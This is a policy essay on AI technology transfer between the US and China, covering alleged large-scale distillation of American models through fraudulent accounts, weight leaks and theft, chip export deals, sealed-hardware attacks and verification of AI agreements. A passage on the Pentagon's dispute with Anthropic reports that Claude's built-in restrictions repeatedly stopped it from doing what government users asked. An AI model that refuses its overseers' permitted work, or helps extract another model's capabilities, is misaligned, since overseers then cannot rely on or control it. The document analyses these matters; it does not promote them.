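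One possible reason companies accept deals that leave their countries worse off is that each company decides alone. Suppose two foreign companies can each earn 30 by transferring technology to enter the Chinese market, but each transfer strengthens Chinese competitors and costs both companies 20. Entering leaves a company 10 better off than staying out, whatever the other does. But if both enter, each earns 30 and loses 40, a net loss of 10. (This example is not taken from their model, in which companies also have less reason to invest in know-how they will have to share.) American AI developers could face the same problem if each negotiated separately with a foreign government.

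Holmes and colleagues' estimates come from a model. They didn't observe a world in which China lacked the policy, and the size of the gains depends on their assumptions about how much technology companies hand over. Company data give some independent support. In a study described by ITIF (2024), Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang looked at more than 270,000 firms with foreign investors between 2000 and 2015 to examine how knowledge spread from such firms and added to China's stock of technology.

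None of this research measures theft, so it can't show whether quid pro quo deals replaced it. At least one case suggests they didn't. In a 2014 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that a Chinese military officer had stolen designs for power-plant pipes from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating over them with a Chinese state-owned company. Westinghouse had already agreed to transfer much of the reactor technology. If the allegation is true, someone in China still wanted the part that the contract left out. A single indictment can't show how common this was, particularly because some thefts are never detected.

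### Factories, know-how and files

Most of these cases involve things that are hard to copy. The National Academies panel thought taking apart a Western product was generally a poor way to learn to make it, especially for advanced chips, because success depends on the manufacturing process. American companies needed great care and considerable time to duplicate a product in their own foreign factories, even with every detail and machine available. A Soviet buyer could therefore get much more from a contract that came with engineers than from a stolen sample. The exceptions were a few machines, such as the bearing grinders, that could produce large quantities of other equipment.

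A thief can copy an AI model's weights without building a factory, and with enough chips the copy immediately works as well as the original. Theft is therefore a closer substitute for a licence than it was for most Cold War technology. Training methods are more like older industrial know-how, because a laggard may need experienced people's help to use them well.

Nuclear deals are also easier to monitor than a deal over AI model files would be. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, take years to build, and use materials that inspectors can weigh, while a copy of a model fits on a few storage drives. Nuclear designs, however, have been easier to steal than plants. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment consortium, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs.

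Hosted access is closer to the supply of reactor fuel. Russia provides fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station and takes the used fuel back, so Iran can get electricity from the reactor without keeping the plutonium it produces. An AI leader has similar control over a hosted model, except that it can't take back answers the laggard has saved for distillation.

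## The record so far with AI

American officials mainly accuse Chinese developers of saving the answers that American models give. The fullest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

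| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Took reasoning, legal and writing skills for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Took coding and mathematical skills, and used "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Improved its models' coding and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Took reasoning and coding skills for its M2 model |
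| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Improved the coding and agent functions of its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

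Some details in the advisory look wrong. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but mid-2025 would still be too early for those two models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and reuse for free, so learning from it is hard to call appropriation.

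Anthropic had already said in February 2026 that three of the companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

It's hard to tell from these volumes how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. But developers mostly use distilled answers late in training, when a few thousand good examples can make a difference.

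DeepSeek responded in 2025, after a referee for the journal *Nature* raised the question. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data could include AI-written text. That response came a year before the advisory and doesn't address the agencies' other claims.

### What Chinese documents show

Some Chinese researchers have published papers describing how they distilled American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further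 train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters.

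These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, because the researchers had no obvious reason to invent it, but they are weaker evidence of the secret campaigns the agencies describe. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents, including a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distill American models in particular.

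A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner had told the Senate much the same. Nobody has published a comparison of two similar models, one trained with distilled data and one without, that could settle the question.

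### A broken contract or a theft

The Reuters review treats distillation as legal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. If the review is right, a company that distills Claude to build a rival has broken a contract but has not committed theft. The advisory also accuses the Chinese companies of violating terms of use, though it describes their conduct much more harshly.

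Whether distillation is treated as a breach of contract or as theft affects what a leading AI company can do about it. For a breach, the company can close the customer's account and sue for damages, but a Californian court's judgment may be worth little against a customer with all its assets in China. If distillation were theft, American prosecutors could bring charges and the US government could ask the Chinese government to act.

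Washington tried the second approach in July 2026, when Commerce Department officials meeting Chinese regulators in Chengdu warned them that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against actual theft, and made no concrete commitments. Beijing gives up little by taking this position as long as it can decide for itself what counts as theft.

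The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a much clearer case. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, while working for Google, Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During the same period, Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another.

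The verdict is stronger evidence than any of the distillation claims, because prosecutors had to prove their case to a jury and the defence could challenge it. But the documents did not include model weights. They were closer to the industrial know-how that Soviet collectors wanted, and someone using them would still have needed chips and skilled engineers.

Google discovered the copying at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. Repeated dealings deter theft less when detection is this slow.

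### Customers who copy

Ding began with access that Google had granted him, and many of the distillers also began with access granted by the companies whose models they distilled. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions to American models in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly distilled Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and also used it for its own software work. If so, Anthropic was selling MiniMax a service while MiniMax copied its capabilities.

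The price of a subscription to an AI model doesn't cover the right to use the model's answers to build a competitor, and that right may be worth far more to the buyer than ordinary use.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a laggard could save $20 million in research by distilling a leader's model, which would lose the leader $5 million in sales. If the laggard had no other way to get the model's answers, the two could agree on a distillation licence at any price between $5 million and $20 million. Now suppose the laggard can instead buy ordinary subscriptions for $1 million and distill without permission, with a 30% chance that the leader cuts it off before it learns anything useful. It expects to gain $13 million this way, so it will pay at most $7 million for a licence. The leader expects to lose $2.5 million without a licence, after counting the subscription revenue, so it will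 accept as little as $2.5 million for one. The two can still make a deal, but the most the leader can get has fallen from $20 million to $7 million.

The leader could improve its terms by raising the chance of cutting the laggard off. The agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual patterns of use and share what they find with each other. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less valuable. This resembles the CIA's supply of defective components to the KGB in the 1980s and carries a similar risk to trust, since an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and might not know why.

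American developers have also withheld access by region. OpenAI began blocking use of its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic already excluded China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese or other excluded owners. All the campaigns in the advisory continued or began after OpenAI's block, so regional limits did not stop distillation, though they may have made it slower or more expensive.

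### Chips that Washington sold and Beijing declined

The largest agreed transfer of AI capability between the United States and China has been in chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, agreed to give the US government 15% of its Chinese revenue from the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the restrictions. Later that year President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

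AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 arrangement. From January 2026, the US government reviewed each export application individually, subject to security conditions. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government instead collected its share as a 25% tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips entered the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. The US government was licensing chip sales to Alibaba in the same year that its security agencies accused the company of distilling American models.

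Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that chip exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The delay increasingly came from the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

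Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If it paid the tariff on the full price of every chip, the US government received about $600 million. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several of the biggest Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

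Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought was probably many years behind.

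This fits poorly with the model of technology transfer by Camacho and colleagues, in which a laggard always accepts dual-use technology if it is offered. The difference is probably that a transfer in their model is permanent. A chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, and the buyer then has to return to a supplier whose government may have changed its policy. Washington had moved from prohibiting H200 sales to licensing them within a few months, so Beijing had reason to doubt that the sales would last.

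The US tightened its policy on rented chips the day before Nvidia's announcement. Chinese companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that a new rule requires an American licence for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the data centre belongs to a US company. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

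In principle, renting out chips is safer for the leader than selling them, because the owner can end the lease. But Chinese companies could rent chips in overseas data centres that they could not legally buy, and officials in Washington cannot easily see what a customer trains on them. The Commerce Department had stopped enforcing an earlier rule in 2025 without replacing it, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

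### Whether restrictions encourage copying

The shortage of chips may be one reason Chinese developers distill American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and the Chinese team keeps the solution and trains its own model on it. On this argument, American chip controls have encouraged Chinese companies to copy American models.

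The best evidence that copying would have continued anyway comes from the United States. Elon Musk's xAI could buy all the American chips it could afford, yet Musk has said it still did some distillation of OpenAI's models. Even for a developer with plenty of computing power, copying an answer takes fewer resources than working it out.

Both arguments could be partly right. Suppose that producing a set of training examples costs a laggard $40 million when chips are plentiful and $80 million when they are scarce, while obtaining them by distillation costs $10 million plus the expected penalty for being caught. The expected penalty must exceed $30 million to deter distillation when chips are plentiful, and $70 million when they are scarce. If it is $20 million, the laggard distills in both cases. So selling the laggard chips might not end the copying, but it could make copying easier to deter.

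The example's assumption that distilled data can replace computing power is only partly true, because a developer also needs chips to train a model on the data and to run it afterwards. Reuters notes that distillation does not reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A laggard with more chips could make better use of the data it collected, so it might distill more.

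The dates can't settle the question. American chip controls began in 2022, two years before the earliest campaign in the advisory, but language models worth distilling also became widely available during those two years. Licensed H200s didn't reach China in quantity until autumn 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping them almost immediately, so it is too early to tell whether the buyers distilled less.

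Opening ordinary access to Chinese customers would probably not have stopped distillation either, because the terms of a legal account still forbid training a competing model on the answers, which is what the distillers wanted to do. They would have needed a licence to distill. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer one, since both companies' terms leave room for exceptions or permission, but they would be helping a competitor.

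It seems most likely that restrictions increased copying without being its main cause. The Soviet record under Western export controls is similarly ambiguous.

### Free downloadable models

A laggard can also get a capable model without buying or stealing anything. Several developers let anyone download their models' weights, and the best of these "open-weight" models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

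A free model reduces what a laggard will pay for a better one. If a closed model is worth 100 to a laggard and the best free model is worth 85, the laggard will pay at most 15. The free model reduces the reward for stealing the closed one in the same way. In the single-prize game with *m* = 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize on arming, so if the prize shrinks from 200 to 30, arming falls from 50 to 7.5.

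With a three-month gap, stealing a model may gain the thief only about three months over waiting for a free one. That might not justify the cost and risk for an ordinary company, but it could for an intelligence service that wanted the model's ability to find software flaws, particularly since the gap in that ability is wider.

The low price means the leader earns less from each advance and so has less to spend on the next one. The leader can't restore its income by negotiating with one rival if another will publish something nearly as good. Arrow worried that buyers would end a seller's monopoly by copying what they bought. Publishing weights can end it even faster, and the publisher doesn't need to have bought anything from the seller.

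Distillation makes the problem worse. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of Claude data, some of what it took from Anthropic may have become available to everyone who downloads a Kimi model, and those people have broken no agreement with Anthropic. The three-month gap may therefore also depend partly on distillation, and could widen if American developers managed to stop it.

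Weights can also become public against the owner's wishes after an agreed transfer. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a version of an older model that Mistral had supplied. Neither leak involved breaking into the developer's systems. Both are limited evidence that handing over a copy is risky even when the recipient is not a rival.

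### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and China held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls.

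At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the alert channel and to a continuing dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, which commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. A breach at a developer or a large distillation campaign might count as an incident, but the statements mention neither.

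*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This was the closest the announced agenda came to sharing technology. Testing methods are useful, and explaining them might reveal something about what a country's own models can do, but they would not do much to help the country that is behind build a better model.

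Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The press accounts of the summit mention no exchange of testing methods and no separate results from the dialogue.

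The two governments made no breakthrough on chip controls, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. None of the announced terms offered China access to American models or weights, or tied chip sales to a promise to stop distilling. The governments discussed distillation in Chengdu and AI risks in the new dialogue, and dealt with chips mostly through licensing decisions, so neither publicly proposed trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

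## Proposed agreements on access to AI and how they could fail

Researchers have proposed more ambitious AI agreements than any that Washington and Beijing have announced. In an agreement on restraint, rivals promise not to do something, such as build a dangerous system or steal one. In an agreement on transfer, a leader lets a laggard use its technology or gives it a share of the benefits. A deal can combine the two, for instance by offering access in return for a promise not to steal. Restraint fails mainly when someone cheats, but a transfer can cause problems even if everyone complies, because it changes what each side can do to the other.

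### Five forms of transfer

| Form | What the recipient gains | What can leak | Who can end it | Motives for theft that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of the latest model | Answers, for distillation | The supplier or its government | Independence, forbidden military uses, research methods |
| Sealed hardware in the recipient's country | Private use that survives a cut connection | Answers, and the weights if the seal fails | The supplier, if the model needs a renewable key | Some independence, blocked military uses, research methods |
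| Licensed copy of the weights | Lasting use and freedom to modify the model | The weights, to anyone | Only the recipient | Newer models, research methods |
| Joint development | A model, know-how and a say in the design | Methods, through the staff | Either side, but nobody can take back what the staff learned | Whatever a partner keeps out of the project, including military work |
| Share of the benefits | Money, or products such as medicines | Almost nothing | Whoever pays | Independence, military use, research methods |

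Hosted access puts the recipient's secrets at risk as well as the supplier's. A ministry that sends documents to a model on foreign computers has to trust the host not to read them, so it may keep its most sensitive work off the service and still want its own model.

Sealed hardware could solve this problem. The supplier encrypts the weights, and a chip in the recipient's country decrypts them only inside a protected area that the operator can't read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running. The supplier can end the arrangement almost as easily as hosted access if the decryption key expires every day, but a key that lasts five years makes the arrangement closer to a licence.

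The weakness is that the recipient has the machine and can take it apart. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. A government could spend far more and keep trying for years.

A recipient with a licensed copy of a model's weights no longer depends on the supplier for that version. But the weights don't show how to train the next model, so the recipient still has reason to steal the supplier's methods.

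Joint development would share the methods too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, mentions a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at all intellectual work.) *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that could develop AI systems or acquire them from companies, then distribute access. Acquiring them might suit a laggard that distrusts the leader, because the laggard would depend on an organisation in which it had a vote. But the leader would have to trust every member with whatever the organisation held.

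Sharing only the benefits is safest for the supplier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Such promises may not last. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns but was reportedly planning to drop the cap by the time of the report. A rival could also spend its share of the money on chips or espionage.

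### Recall and dependence

The supplier fears losing control of what it transfers, and the recipient fears depending on the supplier. Hosted access keeps the supplier in control, while a copy lets the recipient operate independently. A key that expires is a compromise, but the longer it guarantees the recipient's use, the longer the supplier is unable to respond to misuse.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how seriously a recipient can take this fear even when the supplier is in the same country. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions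 but kept these two.

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which it had declined to do. The Pentagon chose the label, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

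On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The court also accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

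A month earlier, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled against the government over a parallel designation under a different law. It found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is running in a national-security system. The company can't see directly how the military uses it and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The judge concluded that the government had punished the company for its criticism.

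The two courts disagreed about the law and the government's motives, but their findings about control are compatible. A supplier can influence a model without a remote switch because it decides how to train each version before delivery. A recipient with its own copy therefore still depends on the supplier for updates. It can test each version before using it, but tests may miss a hidden restriction. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

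The appeals court decided that the Pentagon was entitled to make this judgement about risk, without deciding that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs military AI systems that it can modify and upgrade. China might want the same ability, because it would have more reason than the Pentagon to distrust an American supplier and no legislation to compel it. A foreign government that wanted to modify a model would need the weights and also tools, data and know-how, which the supplier would be less willing to provide.

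A third party might reduce both fears. A software company sometimes deposits its code with an agent, who releases it to customers if the company stops supporting the product. An AI supplier could similarly deposit its model's weights with an agent, who would release them to the recipient if the supplier cut off access without good cause. But the United States and China would have to agree on an agent and on what counted as good cause, and the agent would become another target for thieves.

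### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Inspection might seem an obvious answer to distrust. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse it. In their model, one state could secretly build up its arms, and its rival offers it better terms for not doing so. The state will keep the deal, without inspections, if

$$d\,[q+t(1-q)]\,V \ge d\,q\,W-k$$

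where *q* is the chance that a build-up succeeds within one period, *t* is the chance that the rival detects an unsuccessful one, *V* is the most that the deal can offer as a reward, *W* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

Suppose *d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.3, *V* = 80, *W* = 100 and *k* = 5. The expected gain from cheating is 22. Even if the rival never detects an unsuccessful attempt, the expected loss is 21.6, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful build-up immediately becomes known. A 1% chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt is therefore enough to deter cheating.

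A successful theft can stay secret. If the thief loses the reward only when the victim detects the theft, the left side shrinks to *dtV*, and the victim needs about a 31% chance of detecting it instead of 1%. This calculation adapts their formula and is not one of their results. A promise not to steal therefore needs much better monitoring than a promise not to build weapons that everyone will eventually see.

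Better monitoring can also expose other secrets, such as where a state's forces are weak. Suppose each 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 6 to the inspecting side, and keeping the deal is worth 15 to it. Above 25% detection, the inspecting side gains more by exploiting those secrets than by keeping the deal. But it needs at least 31% to be sure the other side complies, so no level of monitoring works. If each 10 points revealed secrets worth only 4, any level between 31% and 37.5% would work.

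Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage, but not armies or air forces.

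### Data centres and stolen files

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks. It draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that arms control agreements are most likely when inspectors can easily tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI fits both conditions poorly.

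Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better, because it would need the largest data centres, which a rival could observe from outside. States could also keep those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would learn less. They acknowledge that this gets harder if developers can train such a system in many smaller places or with much less computing power.

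The argument seems stronger for finding data centres than for learning what happens inside them. A satellite can photograph a building and its power supply, but it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a service with millions of users. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the software or the chips' records, which might reveal a company's training methods and its customers' data.

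*Against racing to AGI* identifies this as a central research problem and cites work from 2025 on possible remedies. One line of research concerns chips that could report on their own use, for example by showing that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model. Another concerns ways for outsiders to evaluate a company's AI without either side revealing its secrets. These techniques would help with an agreement on restraint more than with a ban on theft.

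To verify that a state wasn't stealing, inspectors would need access to its intelligence services, which no state is likely to permit. They could instead search its data centres for stolen weights, perhaps using sealed software that compared two models and reported only whether they matched. But a thief could keep the copy somewhere else or retrain it until it no longer matched. The comparison would also miss a distilled model, which would contain none of the original weights.

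One advantage for monitoring is that theft can leave traces on the victim's own computers. A leader can study its own logs without inspecting anyone, much as the naval powers could count ships without entering one another's dockyards. But if it accuses a rival, it may have to reveal how it detected the theft to convince other governments, and the next thief will then avoid the same mistake. Coe and Vaynman note that other researchers have found a similar dilemma in disclosing evidence of cheating.

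Politics may matter as much as technique. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, an AI agreement that looks hopeless under one pair of governments might become feasible when one of them changes. But the same change could make the other side doubt that a promise of access will last.

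### Whether rivals would rather hold back

The case for restraint depends on whether a country would rather race alone or have nobody race. *Against racing to AGI* uses payoff tables to compare the possible outcomes, as do Katzke and Futerman. Readers can use these tables to calculate how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it prefers to hold back too.

| View | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race | Confidence needed |
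|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing, as *Against racing to AGI* describes them | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the other two rows, each country wants to race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could make restraint possible. The percentages are only illustrations, since *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

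The two sides disagree about the order. Opponents of racing argue that even the winner might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or put too much power in a few hands. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else. Someone who thinks the winner could both control its AI and dominate its rivals would reject the lower two rows, and would want penalties strong enough to change the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for enforcement, though it mentions severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

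In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this could buy time but might lead to war, for example if a state attacked the wrong data centre. Better algorithms may also eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, leaving nothing obvious to attack.

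Protection against theft could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. Security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs, and a rival that can't sabotage a project covertly may be left with only missile strikes. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that rivals may keep pace with an American superintelligence project if they can steal from it, but may attack it if they can't. A ban on theft could therefore make war more likely unless the leader also showed restraint or transferred enough technology to keep the laggard from falling too far behind.

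### What a leader might share

Dennis and colleagues suggest that the country leading in AI could share its benefits on condition that other countries follow safety rules. Sharing benefits could also discourage racing, because losing the race would harm countries less. But they warn that sharing the technology itself can encourage racing.

For example, suppose a race costs 10 to enter and the winner gets 100. A laggard with a 5% chance of winning stays out. If the leader's technology raises the laggard's chance to 20%, the laggard expects to gain 10 by racing, so it enters. It would stay out again if it were offered a share of the benefits worth 15 that it would lose by racing. The leader could offer this share without the technology, but this creates another commitment problem, because the laggard would have to believe that the payments would continue after it had fallen hopelessly behind.

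Dennis and colleagues also expect that leading states may refuse to share anything valuable, or may use what they share to coerce countries that come to rely on them. Their proposals are mostly for low- and middle-income countries. They discuss sharing with competitors only briefly, suggesting that the United States might do so in a restricted form if it became extremely dominant and wanted to reassure its competitors. The United States already gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in orbit, but that is an easier case because a collision would harm both countries.

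Countries could also share safety information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should give to similar institutes in other countries.

| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of AI incidents, testing software |
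| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed testing methods, forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network | Weights, training secrets, access or test results before release, reports of break-ins at AI companies |

Even safety research can help a rival. To find out whether a model can assist with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out its best performance, and an attacker could use the same methods. Thurnherr also notes that making a model safer can make it more reliable and therefore more useful.

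Nearly everything that a laggard would want to steal is in the bottom row, even though this network was created for cooperation on safety. Sharing the information in the top row could build trust, but it wouldn't be a substitute for what a laggard could get by theft. The reports of break-ins are also a problem, because a leader might need to share them to convince others that a rival had broken a promise not to steal.

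### Hosted access in return for no theft

The simplest agreement that might replace theft is one in which a leader sells hosted access and cuts the laggard off for good if it catches it stealing. Suppose access is worth 20 a year to the laggard after it pays the fee, and *d* = 0.9. The access it expects from next year onwards is then worth 180 today. The laggard could also steal the current weights, at a cost of 15. The copy would be worth 60 this year, for instance in military uses that the host forbids, and would then be obsolete. (All these numbers are invented.)

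The laggard gains 45 from the theft but risks the 180, so the theft is not worth attempting if the leader has at least a 25% chance of detecting it. Small changes in the assumptions can make the penalty much weaker.

| Situation | Future access at risk | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard will always need access | 180 | 25% |
| It expects to need access for ten more years | 117 | 38% |
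| It expects to need access for five more years | 74 | 61% |
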